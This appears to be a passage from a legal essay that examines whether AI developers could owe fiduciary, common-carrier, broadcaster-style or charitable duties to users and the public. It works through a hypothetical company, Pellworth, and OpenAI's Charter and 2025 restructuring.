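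Lange's treatment of good faith is more debatable. Suppose a developer makes its assistant argue with users more often because it thinks this is good for them. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose money. Lange still regards this as a breach, because users never authorised the developer to decide how they should live. Yet the duty of care requires a developer to look for harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence or delusion, and to act on it, so the developer has to judge whether a user is coming to harm or just prefers a flattering assistant. Lange recognises the difficulty and suggests letting independent reviewers check that judgment.

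He describes the developer's control as "held in trust" for users, not for the public. He offers the duties he proposes as a guide to how companies should organise themselves rather than as grounds for a lawsuit. He leaves aside models that people download and run themselves, cases in which users' interests conflict, and people who use an assistant because an employer or institution requires it. The last exception covers much of Pellworth's business, such as a doctor who uses its system because her hospital bought it. The system also affects people who have never used it, such as a woman whose benefit claim it flags.

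Balkin proposed a different remedy for people outside the relationship. He called the harm that automated decisions can do to them "algorithmic nuisance" and compared it to pollution. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes his proposal as making companies bear the costs they shift onto others. The woman with the flagged claim could then demand compensation from Pellworth without showing that it had ever promised to act for her.

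### Berle and Dodd on managers as trustees

During the Great Depression, two American law professors argued over whether company managers are trustees for shareholders or for the community. Adolf Berle of Columbia wrote in *Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust* (1931) that managers may use their powers only for the benefit of all the shareholders. He worried about insiders who used those powers to enrich themselves, for instance by issuing cheap shares to friends. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932). He thought the public increasingly expected business to perform a social service as well as make a profit, and that managers should be free to look after workers and customers too.

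Berle had some sympathy with Dodd's aims, but he thought a duty to everyone would not bind managers in practice. Courts knew how to enforce shareholders' claims, and he refused to weaken those claims until somebody could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else".

The two offers for Pellworth show what he was afraid of. If the directors owe a duty only to shareholders, they need a good explanation for turning down the higher offer. If they owe a duty to the whole community, they can refuse it to protect the hospitals or accept it because the money will pay for research. They can also refuse it to keep their jobs and claim that they are protecting the hospitals. A judge would find it hard to prove them wrong in any of these cases.

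Later in 1932 Berle and the economist Gardiner Means ended *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* by suggesting that shareholders' claims should give way once the community worked out a convincing set of obligations for companies. In 1954 Berle conceded that the argument had been settled in Dodd's favour, though he later explained that he was describing what had happened, not endorsing it.

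Berle's fear has persisted since the concession. According to *The Third Way*, managers overwhelmingly use their freedom from shareholders to benefit themselves, through higher pay, perks and self-dealing. But the article proposes duties to other people that courts can enforce, which is close to what Berle was asking for. Gatti and Ondersma (2023), in *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform*, warn instead that making company law serve everyone could obstruct outside regulation that would protect people better, a concern closer to Khan and Pozen's.

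Delaware's courts remain closer to Berle's original position. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder in Meta, Facebook's parent company, used shareholders' own interests to argue for something like Dodd's conclusion. Most investors own shares in many companies, so a practice that enriches Meta but damages the wider economy may leave them worse off. The shareholder argued that directors should therefore avoid it. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case because directors owe duties to investors as shareholders in their own company, not as owners of other companies. Pellworth's directors could not use the public's interest as investors to justify an expensive safety measure, although they could adopt it to protect Pellworth from lawsuits or lost customers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general goes much further, because it requires directors to disregard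 shareholders' returns when they decide questions of safety.

### OpenAI's promise to humanity

In the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to use its influence for everyone's benefit and to avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly. The Charter is not a corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with the state and that binds its directors.

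Using the word "fiduciary" doesn't make someone a fiduciary, but an express promise to act for others is normally good evidence of an undertaking to do so. OpenAI's Charter is more explicit evidence than a chatbot's friendly manner. The difficulty is that most people have never heard of the Charter and can hardly have relied on it. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job because of the promise has a stronger case. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract, but she could probably get only compensation for herself and could not make OpenAI act for humanity.

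A person can also create a trust by declaring that she now holds her own property for somebody else, but she has to identify the property. OpenAI did not identify in its Charter any weights, shares or money that it would hold in trust.

Courts are also reluctant to enforce broad statements of good intentions. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the ethics code he had promoted, but in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because it considered the code aspirational. Specific promises to customers are easier to enforce. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users by telling them they could keep information private and then making it public. The Commission could bring a similar case if OpenAI promised to delete users' conversations but kept them, though a promise to benefit humanity would be much harder to enforce.

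The Charter contains one fairly specific commitment. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer and help it if that developer had good values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI first. It suggested, as a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI left the details for later agreements and would itself judge the rival's values and chances, so the promise binds it only weakly, as a duty would bind a trustee who could decide when it began. However, OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published the Charter, so charity law could hold it to its purposes even if the Charter is unenforceable.

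### Serving people who disagree

A duty to humanity would also have to work when people want different things. LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* gives the example of eBay, which has to serve both the buyer and the seller in a sale. A lawyer should not represent both, and the article concludes that eBay is therefore not a fiduciary for either. By that reasoning, nobody could be a fiduciary for humanity.

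Trust law is less strict than this. Pension trustees serve retired people who want higher payments now and young workers who want the fund to grow, and they must be impartial between the two groups. Benthall and Shekman explain that impartiality means weighing these interests without self-interest or favouritism, and that it doesn't require treating everyone equally. So a fiduciary can serve people whose interests conflict, but pension trustees have a settled list of members and rules about what each is due.

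Some theorists of government think the idea can work without such a list. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), Evan Fox-Decent, a legal philosopher at McGill University, argues that a state is a fiduciary for everyone subject to its power, whether or not they have consented, much as a parent is for a child. A state cannot be loyal to each person the way a lawyer is to a client, so it owes all of them fairness and proper regard for their interests. Ethan Leib, David Ponet and Michael Serota, who have applied fiduciary ideas to judges and legislators, stress that a fiduciary should talk to the people she serves instead of assuming she knows what they want. Pellworth could do this by consulting doctors, patients and benefit claimants. But Fox-Decent's theory concerns public powers that no private person is entitled to hold, so it applies to Pellworth mainly where the firm has taken over a public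 decision, such as which benefit claims to delay.

Seth Davis, an American law professor, rejects the fiduciary analogy even for governments. In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), he argues that private fiduciary law works because a judge can compare what a trustee did with the interests of a particular group or with a defined purpose. Citizens disagree about what their government is for, so a judge who told an official what loyalty to the public required would often be taking a political side. Davis would rather rely on elections and on institutions that check one another.

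His argument is less convincing when an official takes a bribe, because a judge can condemn self-dealing without deciding what the best policy is. It is strong when an honest official has to choose between two groups. An AI developer facing that choice is harder to correct than the official, because voters can remove a government but nobody outside Pellworth elects its board.

### Which public?

Suppose Pellworth has an improved system that reads hospital scans more accurately and would prevent 200 deaths a month, all in the United States. Its engineers discover that the system could also help someone make a dangerous virus. Fixing this would take six months, and the delay would result in 1,200 deaths. The engineers estimate that releasing the system now would carry a 3% chance of an outbreak that would kill 50,000 people around the world, or 1,500 expected deaths (3% of 50,000).

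About one in 25 people in the world is American, and a tenth of Americans use Pellworth's hospitals. If the outbreak killed people everywhere at the same rate, the right decision would depend on whose deaths Pellworth counted.

| Whose lives count | Deaths if Pellworth waits | Expected deaths if it releases now | Fewer deaths if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at its hospitals | 1,200 | 6 | Releases |
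| Americans | 1,200 | 60 | Releases |
| Everyone alive | 1,200 | 1,500 | Waits |

There is a case for each group. The patients depend directly on Pellworth, although most of them never chose it. Citizens share a legislature and courts that could enforce a duty to them, but those institutions have little reason to protect people abroad. Everyone alive best fits OpenAI's promise and includes everyone who might catch the virus, but no court or parliament represents all of them.

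Future people cannot consent or complain, but trustees often have to consider beneficiaries who do not exist yet. Suppose a father left a field in trust, with an aunt as trustee, so that his daughter received the rent for life and her future children then received the field. The aunt could not let a tenant ruin the soil in return for a high rent now. A court could also appoint someone to speak for the unborn children. The court could use the father's deed to determine what the children were due, but no such document exists for humanity.

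The interests of future people can also outweigh every other consideration. Suppose an engineer thinks that an immediate release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive, plus an expected loss of 100,000 future lives if another 100 billion people would otherwise be born. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so a board could almost always find a reason to delay a release if it wanted to, or dismiss the estimate as a guess if it didn't. Berle's problem comes back, because the board would not have to fear being proved wrong in court either way.

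Fiduciary duty still rules out some ways of making the decision. The directors could not release the system early for the sake of bonuses tied to the launch date, and they would have to tell whoever supervised them about the virus. They would also have to look for a better option, such as giving hospitals a version that only reads scans. If that worked, it could save most of the 1,200 patients without exposing everyone else to the virus. If it did not, the directors would still have to choose between patients in American hospitals and strangers abroad, and they could not use a duty to "humanity" to decide between them.

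## Private businesses with public duties: utilities, broadcasters and platforms

For centuries, the law has regulated whom ferrymen, railways and telephone companies must serve and what they may charge, while letting them own their boats, tracks and wires. These duties are less demanding than a trustee's. A ferryman may run his boat for profit as long as he carries everyone who pays a fair toll. A legislature could impose similar duties on Pellworth without deciding what "humanity" wants.

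### From the only wharf to Chicago's grain

Sir Matthew Hale, an English chief justice of the 1670s, wrote that a man who builds a wharf may usually charge whatever his customers agree to. But if it is the only wharf in the port, everyone who lands goods there has to use it, and he may charge only a reasonable rate. The wharf is then "affected with a public interest", like a street someone lays out on his own land. In 1810 an English court applied Hale's rule to the London Dock Company, which had the only warehouses in London where importers could store wine before paying duty on it.

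Hale's phrase entered American constitutional law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). In 1874 nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain warehouses. The harvests of seven or eight western states passed through these warehouses on their way east. The firms agreed on their prices every year and published them in the newspapers. Illinois set a maximum price and required a licence. One firm, Munn & Scott, ignored the law, paid a fine and argued that the state had taken its property without due process.

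Chief Justice Morrison Waite upheld the law. He reasoned that an owner who devotes his property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for as long as that use continues. The law applied even though the firm had built its warehouse before the law existed. Illinois paid no compensation, whereas a government that seized Pellworth's weights would probably have to.

Justice Stephen Field, who later wrote the opinion that kept Chicago's harbour in public hands, dissented. He argued that Waite's test would let a legislature fix almost any price, since the public also needs houses, cloth and books. Justice Joseph Bradley soon offered a narrower reading. The encyclopedia article *Affected With a Public Interest* describes it as tying the doctrine to monopoly. Pellworth has competitors, so it seems less likely to qualify on Bradley's reading. But a hospital that needs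 a year to switch cannot use those competitors right away. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) calls a firm a "functional monopoly" if high switching costs leave its customers in that position.

In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Supreme Court let New York set the price of milk and stopped requiring a business to belong to a special class before a state could regulate its prices. A state now needs only an adequate reason, much as Field had feared. A legislature can therefore regulate an AI system without proving that it resembles a wharf. But *Munn* and *Nebbia* only permit regulation, so Pellworth has no duty to its customers under either case until a legislature acts.

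### What a carrier or utility owes

A common carrier offers to carry goods, passengers or messages for anyone who pays. "Public utility" is a broader term for a business that supplies an essential service, such as water or electricity, under special rules. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that lawmakers never had a checklist for deciding which businesses to include. They looked for similarities to businesses already covered, and at various times included blacksmiths, slaughterhouses and insurers. Most of these businesses supplied a service that many other activities relied on, in a market where competition worked badly.

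The oldest duty is to serve everyone who will pay and follow reasonable rules. A railway may still refuse a leaking drum of acid, because it does so for safety rather than because of the customer's opinions. Pellworth could likewise refuse to help someone make a virus. Wetmachine's *My Insanely Long Field Guide to Common Carriage, Public Utility, Public Forum* observes that nobody campaigns for phone companies to cut off white supremacists, because people accept that the companies have no choice. A duty to serve would also protect Pellworth from pressure to drop unpopular customers.

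Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, distinguishes phone networks, which must carry all lawful traffic, from social media platforms, which it thinks should be free to remove lawful but harmful posts. A law on AI could adopt the phone networks' duty to serve customers without their duty to carry everything customers send. Pellworth would then have to sell the opposition party the same service as everyone else, but its system could still refuse to write racist speeches for any party.

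A carrier also may not discriminate unjustly in price or quality. It can charge less for bulk orders because they cost less to handle, but any difference in treatment needs a reason of that kind. Slowing a customer's service because of her politics is unjust discrimination, even if no rule mentions speed. This answers the objection that regulation would still let Pellworth leave the party's account open but make the service unbearably slow.

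Prices must be reasonable, and in industries such as electricity a regulator often works them out from costs:

permitted revenue = running costs + (capital invested × permitted rate of return)

Suppose Pellworth has $12 billion invested in machines and training and spends $5 billion a year running its system. At a permitted return of 10%, it may collect $6.2 billion from customers, of which $1.2 billion is profit, about half of what it now pays in dividends. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company regulated this way has an incentive to spend too much on capital. If Pellworth bought another $1 billion of chips, its permitted profit would rise by $100 million even if its customers gained little from them. The regulator would also have to decide how long a model keeps its value when a better one may replace it within months.

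The last duty is to keep providing the service. In *Munn* Waite assumed that an owner could escape regulation by closing the business, but later statutes limited that freedom. A telephone company, for example, generally needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it stops serving a community. A similar rule would prevent Pellworth from leaving a hospital without a system after ninety days' notice.

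A utility that meets all four duties owes its customers service on fair terms but not loyalty.

### Broadcasters as public trustees

American broadcasting law requires more than fair terms. By the mid-1920s so many radio stations were transmitting on the same frequencies that their signals interfered with one another. In 1927 Congress required each station to hold a temporary federal licence. Licensed stations must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and regulators came to call licence holders public trustees. The FCC must also approve any transfer of a licence.

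In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused to give him free time to reply. The FCC ordered it to give him the time under the fairness doctrine, a policy that required stations to cover public controversies and present opposing views. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so nobody had a constitutional right to a licence, and the government could require licence holders to act as "a proxy or fiduciary" for the community. It held that listeners' right to hear different views took priority over the station's right to choose what to air.

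The FCC seldom enforced these duties strictly. It renewed the licence of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, despite complaints that the station suppressed coverage of the civil rights movement. An appeals court overturned the renewal in 1969. After Congress told stations in 1990 to serve children's educational needs, some listed the cartoon *The Jetsons* as educational. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987. In 1996 Congress extended licences to eight years, from an original limit of three, and stopped the FCC from considering rival applicants when a station sought renewal.

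Officials can also threaten a business through its licence. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, hinted at action against ABC's stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for several days. If Pellworth needed a licence to run its system, it would find it harder to refuse the government's demand for an unrestricted copy.

The reasoning in *Red Lion* does not apply to AI developers, because they do not need a frequency from the government. Advanced chips are scarce too, but that is because they are hard and expensive to make, whereas two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court did not treat high costs as a sufficient reason for regulation. It struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates space to answer a newspaper's attacks, even though it acknowledged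 the argument that few people could afford to start a competing newspaper.

A bill that Representative Pramila Jayapal announced before the November 2026 elections would create the licence that AI companies now lack. Every AI company in the United States would need a public charter modelled on those of banks, and could lose it for serious misconduct, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. The government would test models before release and control a "kill switch". A charter could include a broadcaster's duties as conditions, but Congress could not justify them by the scarcity of frequencies, and courts restrict the limits on speech that the government can attach to a permit.

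### When the Constitution binds a private firm

The U.S. Constitution protects free speech and equal treatment mainly against the government, a limit courts call the state action rule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers?* points out that the U.S. Postal Service would violate the Constitution if it refused to deliver Ku Klux Klan or anti-vaccine publications. A private courier could refuse to deliver them without violating the Constitution.

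A private owner can occasionally take the government's place. A shipbuilding company owned all of Chickasaw, Alabama, an otherwise ordinary town with streets, shops and a post office. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a pavement there after the company had forbidden it, and Alabama convicted her of trespassing. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that the more an owner opens his property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's constitutional rights limit his control.

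That sentence, taken alone, would cover Pellworth, which opens its system to anyone who pays. But the Court later refused to apply it to shopping centres, and in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) it confined the principle to a few functions. A private nonprofit ran New York's public access television channels, which the city had set aside for residents' own programmes. The nonprofit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the nonprofit was not a state actor, because governments have not "traditionally and exclusively" run such channels. That test covers holding elections and governing a town, but not supplying a computer program.

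Pellworth might still count as a state actor when it carries out the government's own duties. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court held that a private doctor whom North Carolina paid to treat prisoners was acting for the state. If Pellworth's engineers decide which benefit claims to delay, the claimants could make a similar argument. Officials also may not use a company to punish speech they could not punish themselves, as the Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

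The Constitution can also protect the company from its customers' demands. A 2021 Florida law set fines of $250,000 a day for large social media platforms that removed a candidate for statewide office. Florida's legislature justified it by likening platforms to utilities and common carriers, as Bhagwat (2022) notes in *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers*. Texas passed a related law that barred platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the laws' main targets, such as Facebook's news feed, and not services such as direct messages. But a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of opinion.

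A law requiring Pellworth's system to give politically balanced answers would be hard to defend under *Moody*, because training the system to answer in a certain way resembles editing a feed. A law against closing accounts would be safer, since refusing to sell a political party a general-purpose tool resembles refusing it an email address. Pellworth would reply that the system writes campaign speeches, and that the Court held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites whose message she opposed. But she would have designed each site herself, whereas nobody at Pellworth reads the party's drafts, and nobody would take them for Pellworth's opinions. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are anyone's protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide,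 that Character.AI's output was speech.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

Sam Altman has said that he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the most detailed legal case for regulating AI like a utility. They divide the industry into four layers, each relying on those beneath it, and propose different rules depending on which layers a few firms control.

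| Layer | Who has power there | Proposed rule | What it would mean for Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers and manufacturers, such as Nvidia and TSMC | Equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce | It could buy chips on the same terms as bigger rivals |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Separation from the layers above; open access at published prices | Its landlord could not favour a competing model of its own |
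| Models | A few developers that can afford the training | Equal access to models and the interfaces to them | It would have to serve other software makers on equal terms |
| Applications | Many firms | Mainly competition, which the rules for the other layers would protect | Its own hospital product could get no better access than a rival's |

The separation rule comes from the railways. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads, with one exception, from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to a duty of equal treatment where both would work, because a regulator can easily see whether a cloud company owns a model. To prove unequal treatment, the regulator has to examine prices and service in detail, or rely on complaints from businesses that are afraid to anger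 their supplier.

They see little hope in antitrust suits, which come after the damage is done and proceed one company at a time. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to make monopolists share their facilities. They don't expect free, downloadable models to solve the problem either, because anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. Amazon, for instance, built its own database service on the work behind MongoDB, an open-source product.

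Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection that AI changes too fast for regulation by arguing that the industry's structure is fairly stable even though the models change. A government that waits may also face companies too powerful to regulate. This is convincing for chips and cloud computing, but less so for models. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Chinese firm DeepSeek matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. If newcomers can do that, detailed price control of models would address a problem that competition may already be reducing. AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers?* suggests a middle course for social media, imposing some carrier duties while a company's power lasts and expecting new entrants to end it. A law on AI could include an expiry date for the same reason.

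US airline regulation is the best evidence for worrying about capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Over the next forty years it admitted no new major airlines. Flights within California and Texas, which the Board did not regulate, cost roughly half as much as interstate flights of similar length. A board that licensed AI models could protect Pellworth from competitors in the same way, particularly if it relied on Pellworth's engineers to explain the technology.

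AI companies already want to influence the design of the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that they welcome regulation as long as they write it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry self-regulator modelled on the one for American stockbrokers, and that Altman and Musk praised the idea. Sitaraman answers that utility law often benefits businesses by design, since it also aims to build reliable services that other firms can use. This does not excuse what happened to air fares, but it suggests keeping duties to serve separate from permission to enter the market. A law can require established developers to treat customers equally without giving anyone the power to exclude a new developer.

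Congress had not gone that far by late 2026. The nearest bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. It concerns AI agents, programs that shop or manage accounts for a user. Large online platforms would have to admit outside agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million American customers and would have required them to report why they denied access and to allow appeals, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists AI services among the platforms covered, so the operator of a popular chatbot might have to admit a rival's agent. But an agent gets only the access its user has, so the bill would not help a party whose own account Pellworth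 had closed. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill that calls for independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, neither of which would reopen the account.

### The candidate's closed account

Six weeks before the election, Pellworth closed the account of the party whose candidate had promised to break the company up. The party demanded the account back, and the outcome would differ under each body of law.

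| Law that applies | Must Pellworth restore the account? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Only if it broke a notice clause | Ninety days' notice would have run past election day |
| Common carriage | Yes | Political hostility is not a reasonable ground for refusing a paying customer |
| A broadcaster-style licence | Yes, if it includes candidates' rights | Candidates have a right of access to the service |
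| The Constitution alone | No, unless officials were behind the closure | Pellworth is a private company |
| A statute that protects candidates' accounts | Probably | Supplying a general-purpose tool is less expressive than editing a feed |
| A trust for the public | Yes | Pellworth used its power to protect itself |

Even if the contract has a notice clause, Pellworth could lawfully give notice in the spring and close the account before the autumn vote. Federal civil rights law does not help either, because it forbids hotels and restaurants to turn people away for their race or religion but not for their politics. A few places, including the District of Columbia, protect political affiliation.

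Broadcasting law already gives federal candidates a right to buy reasonable amounts of airtime. The Supreme Court upheld that right in *CBS v. FCC* (1981). The three main television networks had refused to sell President Carter's campaign half an hour in December 1979 because they thought it was too early for campaigning. Under a similar rule for AI, Pellworth would have to consider what the candidate needed instead of applying a blanket policy. A rule that covered only candidates would leave out a trade union or a newspaper that made the same threat to break up the company.

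Common carriage is the best answer, because it also protects the union and the newspaper and doesn't require anyone to judge the system's political balance. The party would show that it had paid and obeyed the rules, and Pellworth would then have to give a reason for closing the account. If Pellworth had evidence that campaign staff were using the system to break into a rival's computers, it could keep the account closed. But a regulator could easily take longer than six weeks to decide, and a ruling in the new year would do little to help a losing candidate. The statute would therefore need to require Pellworth to keep the service running during the dispute unless it could show an immediate danger.

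A publicly run AI system would give the party an alternative. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for such systems, argues that regulation lets a society slow companies down but not direct them, and wants governments to fund AI that everyone can use free or at cost. Like the Postal Service, a government-run system could not lawfully refuse the candidate because of her views. But she would have to trust her campaign's drafts to a service run by the government she was trying to replace.

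## OpenAI and the law of charitable assets

OpenAI began as a charity, so the public has a legal claim on it that nobody has on Pellworth. A charity may use its assets only for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue if it uses them for anything else. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit with that purpose still legally controls the company that trains and sells OpenAI's models, but nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

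### How a gift becomes tied to a purpose

Suppose a widow gives $1 million to a corporation set up to run lifeboats. The corporation owns the money, and no trustee holds it for a named person. But the directors may not share the money among themselves or spend it on an opera house. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter about OpenAI, cites the Delaware Supreme Court's explanation in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that a charitable corporation exists for a limited purpose and not for business in general, so the people who control it have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets.

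The directors may not switch to a different good cause either. Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles leased its building to a private company and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court held that the charity had to keep using its assets to run a hospital because that was its purpose, even though the clinics were charitable too.

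The beneficiaries of a charity can seldom sue it, so the state attorney general acts for them. California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts, checks that charities follow their founding documents, and protects their assets. These duties extend to charities from other states that hold assets in California, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's attorney general, elected by the voters of a state with about a million people, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

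A charity's board can usually amend the charity's purposes for the future, but property the charity already has generally stays tied to the old ones. To free that property, someone must ask a court to apply the doctrine of *cy pres*, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". If the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, the court picks a new one close to it. *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) concerned money left to campaign against slavery. The United States had since abolished slavery, so a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed slaves.

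A charity that becomes unexpectedly rich does not meet this test. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. After the shares grew to more than $300 million, the foundation managing them wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused because people in Marin could still use the money.

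### From laboratory to company, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly because they did not want Google, which answers to shareholders, to build AGI first. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman imagined a structure in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit while its staff were paid like start-up employees. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations.

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions for computing power, more than donors would give. It created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit's board in control and a cap on what investors could earn. For the first investors the cap was 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if the stake earned $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those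 who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit would also govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A court could have upheld the board's legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not have made the employees stay, and OpenAI could not have trained its models without them.

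OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would receive shares, hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors wanted a simpler structure and that its rivals could offer ordinary shares to investors and to OpenAI's own employees.

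In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, among them the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, sent the first of the Not for Private Gain letters, which asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. They argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well for everyone, and that winning the race to build it was only one means to that end. They said the nonprofit's board could already consider investors' interests when this helped the mission, so it would need the new structure only to serve investors at the mission's expense.

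They also compared the plan to a hypothetical nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The Queen of Angels case supports them, since it involved a similar move by a hospital that turned itself into a funder of clinics. But control of a leading developer is only a means to OpenAI's purpose. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a critical account of the restructuring, describes a case in which giving up control might serve the mission better. An independent charity with $150 billion could campaign for binding limits on every developer, whereas one careful company can slow only itself. OpenAI was not proposing such a charity.

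### The bargain of October 2025

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of the new public benefit corporation. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October, contains the details. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar conditions the next day in a "statement of no objection".

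| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | Only while it holds its special shares |
| Sales and changes of purpose | The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, amend its mission or create other shares that carry votes for directors | Only while it holds its special shares |
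| Safety and security | The PBC's directors may consider only the mission | The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue |
| The safety committee | It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release | The memorandum names releases, but not training |
| Warning the state | The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the PBC's mission | Notice is not a veto |
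| Public reports | The PBC reports on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | OpenAI chooses most of the contents |

The nonprofit's special shares, called Class N, let it appoint directors regardless of its share of the profits. At the time of the deal, the nonprofit also received ordinary equity worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and was promised more if OpenAI's value rose more than tenfold within 15 years. In return, the deal removed the caps on profits, so an investor whose $10 million stake earned $5 billion would now keep all of it.

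The models' weights belong to the companies beneath the nonprofit. The nonprofit's own charitable assets are its shares and its contractual rights, so charity law limits how OpenAI's models are used mainly by governing how the nonprofit's directors use those rights. Under the memorandum, these directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and "the public beneficiaries". These duties come much closer to a binding duty to humanity than the similar promise in OpenAI's Charter.

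The rule on safety limits what directors may consider. Suppose a six-month delay would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales but make a serious cyberattack less likely. The directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the two, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the lost sales. According to the Charter, however, OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society. A director could therefore still raise the lost money indirectly, by arguing that having $3 billion less for research would let a more careless rival overtake OpenAI. That argument is about the mission, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether the director believed it.

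If Pellworth had this structure, its board could not accept the conglomerate's higher offer without the nonprofit's consent. The nonprofit's directors would have to consider whether the sale served the mission, and the plan to close the hospital service would count against it. A higher price would help only if the money could do more for the mission than keeping control could. The attorney general would then have 21 days to review the sale, starting once he had all the material facts, and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. By comparison, Jennings took more than a year to review the 2025 restructuring. To stop the sale, the attorney general would have to persuade a court.

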